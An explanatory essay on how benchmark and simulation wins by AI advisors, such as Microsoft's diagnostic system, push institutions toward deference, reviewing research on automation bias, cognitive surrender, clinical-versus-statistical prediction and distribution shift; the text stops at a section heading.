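# How AI success in simulations and benchmarks creates pressure to defer to AI advisors

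## How a test result becomes a reason to follow an AI

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in the journal *Science* in which their AI system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of difficult simulated cases. General physicians who could consult reference works correctly diagnosed 36%, according to WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reported the same result, and its full headline ends with "than real doctors".

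Researchers have run similar comparisons in board games, air combat, trading and weather forecasting. Hospitals, armed forces, investors and governments then use the results to decide whether to follow an AI system's advice, and how much freedom to give staff who would rather not. A test score is sometimes a good reason to follow the advice, but nobody may notice when it isn't, because those who rely on the score seldom ran the test themselves.

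### Terms

An *AI advisor* is an AI system that recommends a judgement or action, which a person or institution may accept or reject. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could argue that advanced AI systems are safe, uses the term more narrowly for AI systems that judge the safety of other AI systems. It argues that such advisors must be at least as competent as the human decision-makers and must also be trustworthy, meaning that they consistently give judgements of that quality when they can. A test score is mainly evidence of competence, not trustworthiness.

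An advisor's *track record* is the scored results of its past answers or decisions, along with the conditions under which it produced them. *Simulated performance* is the part of that record that comes from a game, a simulator, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) or a replay of past data rather than from the real task. Scoring requires *ground truth*, an independently established correct answer. In Microsoft's test, this was the final diagnosis that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had printed for each case. In chess, it is the result of the game. For a question like whether a different tax policy would have prevented a recession, ground truth may never be available.

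*Deference* is adopting the advisor's answer because the advisor gave it, instead of using one's own judgement. A doctor who changes her mind after comparing the AI's suggestion with her own findings is weighing advice, but she defers if she enters the AI's diagnosis without forming her own. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes people's use of AI as ranging from treating it as an instrument to "near-total deference". An *override* is a human decision to act against the AI's recommendation.

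The argument for full deference is older than AI. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) presents it as what philosophers call the "track-record" argument. According to the argument, if an authority reliably outperforms you, you will be right most often by replacing your own reasons with its verdict, and weighing its verdict against your own reasons risks lowering your accuracy. Suppose an advisor answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on about 34, and the advisor will be right on 27 of those and the person on 7. If the person overrides the advisor at every disagreement, they will get 70 answers right instead of 90. Overriding helps only if the person can pick out a group of disagreements in which they are right more often than the advisor.

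Lange thinks people sometimes have evidence the AI never had, but an impressive overall record can lead them to assume that the system has already taken it into account. Lange therefore wants the AI's output to count as one reason among others. The resulting rule is closer to deference than this sounds, because users still follow the AI by default. They hold back when the question lies outside the domain in which the AI has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have reasons the AI plausibly did not consider. How much they defer therefore depends largely on how often these exceptions arise and whether they recognise them. People can't determine either from a test score alone.

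### Why institutions test in simulation

A hospital that compared an AI system with its doctors by letting both treat patients would expose those patients to an unproven system. An air force that ran a similar test on real flights would risk aircraft and crews. In a simulator, the same mistakes cause no harm, and testers can repeat them until they understand them.

Real trials are also slow, and the events that matter most may be rare. Microsoft's benchmark uses 304 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes one a week, so the set represents nearly six years of publication. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) describes the cases as among the most complex in clinical medicine. No single hospital could quickly collect a comparable set. AI products change within months, so the system tested in a three-year trial may no longer be sold when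 the trial ends.

Some comparisons are impossible outside a simulation. A government cannot run the same year twice under two budgets. A patient normally has one set of tests, and nobody learns what different tests would have shown. A simulation gives every contestant the same case, with the answer already known.

These are good reasons to start with simulation but weaker reasons to stop there. King and Nori, who work on Microsoft's system, call rigorous testing with health organisations "an essential step before any broader roll out". Such testing is possible in medicine but often not for decisions about war and national policy, so a simulated record is most likely to be the only evidence in the fields where it is hardest to check against the real task.

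### Four steps from a score to a duty to explain

The route from test to deference has the same outline in many fields:

1. A contest produces a score.
2. Someone makes a public claim of superiority on the strength of it.
3. An institution adopts the advisor, through a purchase, a guideline, a rule or just a shared expectation.
4. The burden of justification moves. Overruling the advisor now needs a defence, and following it does not.

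Information about the test is lost at every step, starting with the score itself. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the physicians in Microsoft's study scored 22% without reference works and 36% with textbooks and online references. The system's 83% is nearly four times the lower figure but a little over twice the higher one, so the size of its lead depends on whether the doctors could look things up. An average can also hide the part of a test that matters most. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* compared language models with physicians on an examination in prenatal diagnosis. The models came close to expert level overall, but on questions built around a patient's history and findings, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician. Those questions are the part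 of the examination closest to a clinic's daily work, and a buyer who saw only the total would not know about the gap.

A test result can lose its qualifiers when it becomes a public claim. The headline of Revell (2026), *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, includes the word "generalist", but the title that the same web page supplies to browsers is "Microsoft AI tool diagnoses complex cases twice as well as doctors". The missing word matters because generalists do not usually handle such cases alone. In South Korea, 박 (2026) began the headline of *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* with a phrase meaning "better than doctors", but noted in the last paragraph that specialists or joint teams take on diagnoses this hard in real hospitals.

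Reporters don't deserve all the blame for this. International Business Times UK mentioned the simulation in its subheading, WFMD warned of "an important catch", and Microsoft itself titled its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Anyone who reads on can find the limits, but the short version that spreads leaves them out, and this has been happening for some time. *The AI doctor will see you now*, a study of three British and American newspapers, found that their coverage from 2015 to 2019 tended to present AI as outperforming human expertise, which, according to the study, places AI "above critique and concern".

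A claim of superiority slides easily into a case for adoption. Reason's *AI is already beating human doctors in medical tests* (2026) adds in its subheading that AI could do more to assist doctors "if we let them". That may well be true, but it is a proposal about hospitals resting on a result about tests. Adoption tends to blur the edges of the original result, including which cases the testers used and which version of the system they ran. The best score King and Nori reported in 2025, 85.5%, came from Microsoft's software running on one particular language model, OpenAI's o3. A hospital buying such a product a year later might get a different model under the same name. The task changes as well. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, asks whether a model's outputs stay correct and useful once doctors build them into their own reasoning and routines, and a contest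 between an AI working alone and a doctor working alone does not measure that. (Microsoft's system had not got this far in 2025: King and Nori wrote that it lacked approval for clinical use.)

By the last step, people can lose sight of even the advisor's error rate. Suppose a hospital's AI advisor is right in 83 cases out of 100, and doctors have to give a written reason only when they overrule it. A doctor who does so must also answer for that reason if the patient does badly. When the doctor decides, the 17 cases in which the advisor is wrong may look just like the other 83, so the burden of explaining is the same whether overruling it would cause a mistake or prevent one. Once nearly everyone follows the advisor, nobody records what the staff would have decided without it, and the hospital can no longer tell whether the original comparison between the advisor and the staff still holds.

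The people formally responsible for a decision usually remain so when an AI advises them, but they can lose much of their practical freedom to disagree with the AI. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) notes that US policy on military AI does not absolve people of responsibility when a system is autonomous.

### Evidence, blame and competition

Three different pressures push people towards the advisor's answer, and a person may feel any of them without the others.

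- Evidence: it is probably right.
- Blame: overruling it is risky for me.
- Competition: rivals who follow it will win.

Showing that the test cases were unlike the cases at hand should immediately weaken the evidence for following an AI advisor, but it may not reduce the fear of being blamed for overruling it. That fear depends on what a supervisor or a court will think afterwards, and they may have read only the headline about the test result. A doctor can be fairly sure that the advisor is wrong about a patient and still find it safer to follow its advice.

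Competition depends on beliefs about rivals. Kahn is sceptical of the "first-mover advantages" that states expect from dominating AI, but a state that expects them will hurry whether or not they exist. The pressure can also have a real basis, since Kahn thinks the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East demonstrates the dangers of failing to adopt these tools. In commerce, sellers face competitive pressure as well as users. Lange's conditions for justified deference include sustained accuracy, continuing checks and a way for users to notice failure, but Lange concedes that companies under pressure to release products quickly and cheaply may find these conditions unrealistic.

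Pressure to follow an advisor can be justified. People rely on calculators for arithmetic, and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) considers this legitimate because people understand well enough what a calculator does and what it cannot do. Refusing good advice is also a mistake, and in medicine it can harm a patient, just as accepting bad advice can.

In Kahn's example from naval aviation, all four steps lead to the right conclusion. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick. The flight computer sets the aircraft's attitude and its angle to the airflow so that it clears the deck, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy therefore instructs pilots in its flight manual to "remain out of the loop", and a pilot who grabbed the stick would rightly have to explain why.

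The same sentence of the manual tells the pilot to monitor the launch closely. That instruction guards against *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. The rule also covers only one manoeuvre, which engineers programmed the computer specifically to handle, and it gives a pilot no reason to let go of the stick in a dogfight. A record in simulated dogfights would be a better reason, though how much better depends on how closely the simulator matches the real air, aircraft and opponent. For any advisor, a high score is only a small part of the evidence needed to show that its record supports the particular use someone now wants to make of it.

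## How people respond to an advisor with a better record

Psychologists studied how people use advice from machines long before chatbots, and two of their best-known findings seem to conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found *algorithm aversion*: people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still predicts better than a human. Logg and colleagues (2019) found *algorithm appreciation*: people give advice more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Taken alone, aversion implies that a winning record would persuade few people, since nearly every record contains errors, while appreciation implies that an advisor would hardly need a record to be persuasive.

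### Why people both prefer and abandon algorithms

Dietvorst's participants had watched the algorithm make mistakes, while Logg's received advice without learning how it turned out. People seem to trust a machine a good deal at first but lose that trust quickly when it makes mistakes. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) reviews research in which people preferred a model's recommendations to their own judgement in unfamiliar fields, but lost trust soon after seeing it err. An equal number of correct decisions afterwards did not fully restore that trust.

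Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, note that the preference for algorithms that Logg found weakened when the alternative was people's own prediction rather than another person's. The task also matters. In one experiment that Yin and colleagues describe, people distrusted a system that predicted which jokes they would find funny, although it did better than human recommenders. Expertise can make people more resistant to algorithmic advice. Logg's professional forecasters gave it less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

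People can rely too much on AI advice even without a chatbot's fluent explanations. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) found in *Trust and reliance on AI* that just knowing advice came from an AI led people to follow it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, which often harmed other people.

### Cognitive surrender

The most detailed recent evidence that people follow advice uncritically comes from Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot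 based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

Participants opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8%. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These figures include puzzles on which they never consulted it. People with the chatbot were also nearly 12 points more confident on a 100-point scale than people working alone, and their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of faulty puzzles rose.

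Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting the AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and keeps control of the reasoning. A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Their accuracy fell, but there was no reliable evidence that the deadline changed how well they sorted good advice from bad.

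In the third experiment, half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, but still accepted most of the wrong advice they asked for. Some of the gain came from trying harder in general. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the paid group scored 64.2% and the control group 42.4%, a bigger difference than on puzzles with faulty advice (45.5% compared with 30.7%).

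The participants may have had good reason to trust the chatbot. Nobody had told them that it would be wrong about half the time, and someone who has had good experiences with chatbots may reasonably expect a correct answer to a short puzzle. Shaw describes the experiments as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" in an interview with Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*.

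In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tried to rule out sensible delegation by using a model that was nearly always wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a replication that used only prepared wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%.

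In the next experiment, with no money at stake, people who could ask the AI answered 10% of the questions correctly, compared with 28% for people without it. Their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without AI. Gaining or losing ten cents per answer made people ask for advice a little less often and raised the accuracy of those with AI to 17%. But they still said "I don't know" only 2% of the time, while people without AI said it 21% of the time. When the advice appeared automatically, "I don't know" answers fell by about as much.

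The design shows that the AI's advice did harm in these cases, but it is weaker evidence that people were irrational to consult it. The participants had no record showing that this model was bad at film trivia, and three newer models that the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, often got all but the hardest question right. The participants' confidence is harder to defend. When people in an institution stop saying "I don't know", their colleagues also lose a sign that a question needs checking.

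### When people ignore good advice

In an experiment by the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of California, Santa Barbara, two-thirds of players' decisions disagreed with an AI advisor, however many errors it made. *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019), the laboratory's announcement, describes an online game modelled on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses in every round whether to cooperate. Players had to open the AI's advice for themselves. One version of the AI always recommended the best move, and others made deliberate errors.

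The more familiar players thought they were with the game, the less they used the AI, regardless of its accuracy. Players who claimed to know the game better also did significantly worse than those who claimed to know less. Making the AI more accurate would therefore have done little to get the players who most needed its help to use it.

Some of the difference from Shaw and Nave's results may come from what the researchers counted. The 80% figure for following wrong advice covers only puzzles on which people chose to ask the chatbot. Since they asked on about 53% of the puzzles with a faulty chatbot, they took its wrong answer on roughly 42% of all such puzzles. In the second experiment, people who opened the chat at most once did about as well as people without it. Much of the resistance to AI advice may therefore happen when people decide whether to ask for it, before they read any.

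Confidence probably explains more of the difference. Players who think they know a game have a strategy they want to try, whereas few people are sure about the hairstyle of a minor film character. But confidence is a useful defence against bad advice only when it goes with skill, and the Army's self-declared experts were confident without being skilled. Shaw and Nave found that people who scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were less likely to follow wrong advice.

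### What an accuracy figure changes

In these experiments, people had to guess how good the advisor was. A hospital or a bank will usually have an accuracy figure, and Yin and colleagues tested how seeing one affects people's use of a model's advice. They asked 1,994 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then revise their own. Some read that the model had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, and others got no figure. The model's predictions were the same for everyone.

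People who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the rest. Before they saw any results, the stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it. Halfway through, everyone saw their own score and the model's, which was 80% in every case. After that, the stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation, but its effect was still detectable even though everyone now had the same evidence of how the model performed on the task.

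Further experiments varied the results on that screen. When the model had got only 55% right, people who had read that it was 90% accurate no longer followed it significantly more than people who had read 60%. A wider contrast, between 50% and 90%, still had an effect. When the model had got everything right, the stated accuracy still mattered. Overall, people seemed to compare the model's observed score with their own and to trust it more if it had done better, unless it had fallen far short of its advertised accuracy. Laypeople apparently arrive at something close to the track-record argument for deference on their own.

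Disclosure can also protect people from a poor advisor. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, used transcripts of an old American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. People who did not know how bad the worst advisor was followed it enough that their results fell significantly below what they had achieved alone. Telling them its accuracy prevented the loss. Disclosure made little difference with the best advisor, because people already expected an AI to be about that good.

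The evidence is thin, and not all of it suggests a strong effect. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) gave three groups the same advice about art but told each group a different accuracy for it. The factors that predicted whether people revised their answers, and by how much, had largely similar effects in all three groups. These experiments also tested amateurs on low-stakes questions. None showed professionals the result of a contest like Microsoft's and then measured how they treated the winner's advice.

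### A winning streak makes wrong advice more persuasive

People may also learn how often an advisor is right by using it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people discuss five questions about science, logic or probability with a chatbot. The researchers decided in advance whether the chatbot would argue for the right or the wrong answer to each question.

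One of their four experiments, with 420 students, was a particularly hard test because the chatbot argued for the wrong answer on the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. This question always came last. Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had been right all four previous times persuaded 67% to abandon their correct answer, compared with 21% for a chatbot that had been wrong all four times. The students had learned accurately how reliable the chatbot had been, but this made them easier to mislead when a previously reliable chatbot was wrong.

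Without feedback, the record had no detectable effect. The consistently wrong chatbot persuaded 48% and the consistently right one 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jones and colleagues point out that such feedback is often late, hard to interpret or missing in real life. A person who takes career or investment advice may wait years for the outcome, which will have many other causes.

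In another of the experiments, the advisor was either a chatbot or another participant, and everyone received feedback. A chatbot that had been right four times out of four persuaded people 90% of the time, compared with 55% for one that had been right only twice. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference. One possible reason is that people expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person. Another is that the human advisors often explained correct answers badly, so they got less credit for being right.

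A good record seems mostly to preserve trust that people already have. The chatbots were highly persuasive from the first conversation, and trust fell when feedback exposed errors. This fits the older findings on appreciation and aversion, although a chatbot's arguments may reduce this loss of trust. In an experiment that ended with a question people felt unsure about, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them.

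### Telling good advice from bad

One way to measure how well people tell good advice from bad is to subtract the rate at which they follow wrong advice from the rate at which they follow correct advice. People who always accept advice and people who always reject it both score zero.

Two more experiments allow this calculation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) gave 36 Estonian school students eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Some students had first read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well.

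| Experiment and condition | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment: control | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment: pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*: first interface | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*: fourth interface | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 |
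| Puppart and Aru: basic text | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 |
| Puppart and Aru: text on limits and use | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 |

The tasks differed too much to compare results across experiments, but the comparisons within each experiment are informative. The fourth interface made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was usually right, their results probably improved, and an institution that looked only at total accuracy might wrongly conclude that its staff had become better at judging the advice. The warning text had roughly the opposite effect. Students who read it rejected significantly more correct suggestions. They also accepted fewer wrong ones, but that drop was too small to distinguish from chance in such a small group.

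Judgement clearly improved only when pay was combined with feedback. Shaw and Nave's experiment cannot separate the effects of the two, but feedback probably accounted for much of the improvement. Money alone had no significant effect in Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiment and a modest one in the film experiments.

Rechkemmer and Yin repeated the speed-dating task with models that also displayed their confidence in each prediction. This confidence changed how likely people thought the model was to be right, but it had no reliable effect on whether they followed it. The model's stated overall accuracy and the results people had seen both affected whether they followed it. Other researchers have found that people trust a model more on the predictions it is more confident about, so the question is not settled.

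People's own knowledge can help them resist persuasion by a chatbot. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and found that confidence protected people mainly when their initial answer was right. Their model predicts that a chatbot would persuade 82% of people who were correct but only 50% confident, and 60% of those who were correct and 90% confident. Confidence made much less difference among people who started with a wrong answer. But people usually ask for advice because they lack the knowledge that would protect them.

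### Automation bias

Poor judgement of advice is one part of automation bias. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Nearly all the experiments above measure errors of commission. Errors of omission are harder to observe in puzzles, where every question comes with an answer, but they matter in any job that involves watching for problems.

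A good record can cause both kinds of error even if no one starts out careless. If a system is right 99 times out of 100, checking it rarely finds anything, so people reasonably check less. When the system is wrong, they may no longer be looking at the evidence that would reveal the mistake. People can also pay less attention without agreeing with the AI more often. In the Army's game, players who said they knew the game well became less aware of what was happening in it when the AI explained its suggestions, but they didn't follow those suggestions more often.

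### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) tested whether institutions can avoid choosing between human and machine by keeping both, as many hope to. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g), though it did better than people alone, by 0.64. AI therefore usually helped people, but when the AI was already better than they were, adding people usually didn't improve on its results.

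Combining people with AI produced better results than either alone when the people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing among options. In tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, the average effect was positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so few involved chatbots like today's.

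The 2026 interface experiment illustrates how a human-AI team can do worse than the AI alone. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, and the AI had been right in more than two-thirds of those. If they had accepted every suggestion, they would have followed correct advice 75% of the time. Instead, they followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice only 64% of the time.

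## When a better score justifies following the advisor

Participants in that experiment would have done better if they had never overridden the AI. Psychologists have given clinicians similar advice since the 1950s. Their evidence is stronger because their comparisons used the real outcomes of patients, students and prisoners.

### Formulas against clinicians

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of using information about a person to make a forecast. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the evidence, sometimes with colleagues. In statistical prediction, a fixed formula or table combines it. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that statistical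 prediction did at least as well as the experts in every study, including one where an apparent win for the experts was later corrected to a tie.

A 1943 study compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used an aptitude score and a school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

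Grove and four colleagues later pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour, with forecasts ranging from diagnoses to parole violations. In their full report, published in 2000, the formula was clearly more accurate in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and clearly less accurate in 8. A clear win meant a margin like 60% against 50%. The reviewers left out any study in which the formula had information the clinicians lacked, and in most of the rest the clinicians had more information than the formula. Grove and Meehl could find nothing the eight exceptions had in common. More experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas than novices.

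Dawes, Faust and Meehl explained in *Science* in 1989 some of the reasons formulas often predict better than clinicians. A formula gives the same answer for the same facts, while tiredness or a recent case can shift a person's judgement. Clinicians also seldom find out whether their predictions were right, which makes it hard for them to learn which facts matter.

The philosophers Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, turn these findings into a "Golden Rule": when a statistical rule and an expert predict social outcomes from the same evidence, the rule is at least as reliable and usually more so. This is the best support for deferring to a machine with a better record. But in those studies the outcomes were real and the experts usually had all their normal information, which may not be true in a simulation. A doctor reading a printed case can't see how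 ill the patient looks, so a simulated contest may remove an advantage she would have on the ward.

### The broken leg

Meehl also described the best-known exception. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, and then you learn that the professor is in a hip cast with a broken leg. You should obviously ignore the formula. Clinicians have often used this example to defend overriding formulas, since they too know things about a patient that no formula includes.

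Grove and Meehl answer by dividing the cases into those where the expert agrees with the formula and those where the expert overrides it. In the first group, both are right equally often. If experts were right more often than the formula in the second group, they would also be more accurate overall. They are almost never more accurate overall, so their overrides can't, on balance, be improving on the formula. People treat too many cases as broken-leg exceptions, and they remember the overrides that prevented a mistake better than the ones that caused one.

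The original example is persuasive because anyone can see the cast and understand how it would affect a person's plans for the evening. A parole board member's sense that a prisoner has changed is much less certain, and so is its connection to whether the prisoner will commit more crimes.

Grove and Meehl acknowledge a gap in the argument. Experts may disagree with a formula because they have spotted something special about the case, or just because they have weighed the same facts badly. If the second kind of disagreement is common, it could hide real skill at spotting special cases. Grove and Meehl therefore recommend a high threshold for overriding the formula rather than a ban. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

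The economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang later studied overrides directly in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which examined bail decisions by judges who could see an algorithm's recommendation. Such decisions are hard to score because a court learns what released defendants did but not what detained ones would have done, so the economists developed new methods to evaluate them. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The cases came from a single US city, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Banning overrides there would have improved most judges' decisions but made the best judges' decisions worse.

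People may be better at noticing that a tool has malfunctioned. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied staff who used a risk score to help screen calls to a child-abuse hotline. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow the tool in those cases. They could compare the score with the caller's account, which made their situation closer to a real broken-leg case.

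### When the cases change

Clinicians also objected that a formula from another clinic might not suit their own patients. Grove and Meehl thought this unlikely to matter much. If a formula beats clinicians by 20% in several places and loses 10% of its accuracy in a new one, it still does better than they do. Anyone in doubt could have a clerk count its hits and misses over a few hundred local cases. Grove and Meehl allowed an exception for a clinic whose patients were extremely unlike the others. An AI advisor that has worked only in a simulator may face differences that large as soon as people use it outside the simulator.

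The general name for this problem is *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases on which a system was trained or tested and those it meets in use. To define it, let x be the information the advisor receives, y the correct answer and h(x) the advisor's answer. A loss function, ℓ(h(x), y), gives the cost of that answer. If P is the distribution of test cases and Q the distribution of cases in use, the expected losses are:

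L(h, P) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

L(h, Q) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Q

Most benchmarks weight every mistake equally, so they measure only the error rate. A hospital or an army needs to know the expected loss from following the AI and from following the human, which also depends on how much harm each mistake does. Missing a cancer, for example, usually does more harm than ordering an unnecessary scan, so an advisor can make fewer mistakes than a doctor and still do more harm.

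Statisticians distinguish three ways in which P and Q can differ:

- *Covariate shift*: the inputs change, but the right answer for each input doesn't, so P(x) ≠ Q(x) while P(y|x) = Q(y|x). For example, testers used X-rays of young adults, and the clinic treats mostly old people.
- *Label shift*: some answers become more or less common, but the cases behind each answer look the same, so P(y) ≠ Q(y) while P(x|y) = Q(x|y). For example, half the patients in the test had flu, but in July hardly anyone does.
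- *Concept shift*: the same input now calls for a different answer, so P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x). For example, a sudden loss of smell suggested a different illness in 2020 than in 2018.

Label shift, a change in how common each outcome is, can make a system that scored well much less useful even though the system itself hasn't changed. Suppose a system correctly flags 90% of people who have a disease and correctly clears 90% of those who don't. Its alarms are right 90% of the time in a test where half the people have the disease, but only about 8% of the time in a screening programme where 1% have it, because the healthy people it wrongly flags then far outnumber the sick people it correctly flags.

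Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a system can do on yes-or-no questions when the cases change:

L(h, Q) ≤ L(h, P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The error rate in use is at most the sum of three terms. L(h, P) is the error rate in the test. The distance d(P, Q) measures how much the test inputs differ from the inputs in use, for rules of the kind the system could have learned. Any two such rules disagree on some share of inputs from P and some share of inputs from Q, and d is twice the largest difference between those shares that any pair of rules could produce. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of test error and error in use that any single rule of that kind could achieve. It grows when the same inputs have different correct answers in the test and in use, since no single rule can then do well on both.

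Suppose an advisor's error rate in the test is 10%, half the distance is 0.15 and λ is 0.05. Its error rate in use could be as high as 30%, so the test alone doesn't prove that it will beat a person who is wrong 25% of the time. A hospital can estimate the distance before it knows any diagnoses, by checking how easily a program can tell its patients' records from the test records. But estimating λ requires correct diagnoses for some of the hospital's own patients, which makes concept shift easy to miss.

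The bound is also only an upper limit, so a system may lose no accuracy when the cases change. Grove and Meehl's simple formulas often lost little. A large neural network can represent so many different rules that the distance may be big enough to push the bound above 100%, in which case it guarantees nothing.

### Where the lead changes hands

A change in the mix of cases can change whether an AI or a human is more accurate overall, even if neither gets better or worse at any type of case. For example, an AI might be right in 90% of routine cases and 40% of unusual ones, while a human is right in 75% and 70%. If u is the share of unusual cases, the AI's accuracy is 90 − 50u per cent and the human's is 75 − 5u per cent, so the AI is more accurate only when less than a third of cases are unusual.

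| Share of unusual cases | AI alone | Human alone | AI on routine cases, human on unusual ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87.5% | 74.8% | 89.0% |
| 33.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
| 50% | 65.0% | 72.5% | 80.0% |

A test with 5% unusual cases gives the AI a lead of nearly 13 points, and someone who saw only the totals would have no reason to expect it to do worse on any type of case. A test can also include too many hard cases. If testers deliberately collect them, as Microsoft did with its journal records, the result may be a poor guide to an ordinary clinic, where the ranking could be different.

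The last column assumes that someone can tell which cases are unusual. A doctor will sometimes get this wrong, and the same one-third threshold applies: her overrides improve accuracy only if more than a third of them are in unusual cases. Suppose that 5 cases in 100 are unusual, and she overrides the AI in all 5 but also in 10 routine cases that look odd to her. On average, she will get 11 of those 15 cases right (7.5 routine and 3.5 unusual). The AI would also have got 11 right (9 routine and 2 unusual), so her overrides don't change the total. She would do better than the AI if she overrode it in fewer than 10 routine cases, and worse if she overrode it in more.

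This is a numerical version of Meehl's broken-leg argument. Overriding the AI can be worthwhile even if the person is sometimes wrong, but enough of the cases they override must be ones the AI handles badly. When such cases are rare, even a fairly perceptive person can easily override the AI in too many others.

### Rare disasters and repeated questions

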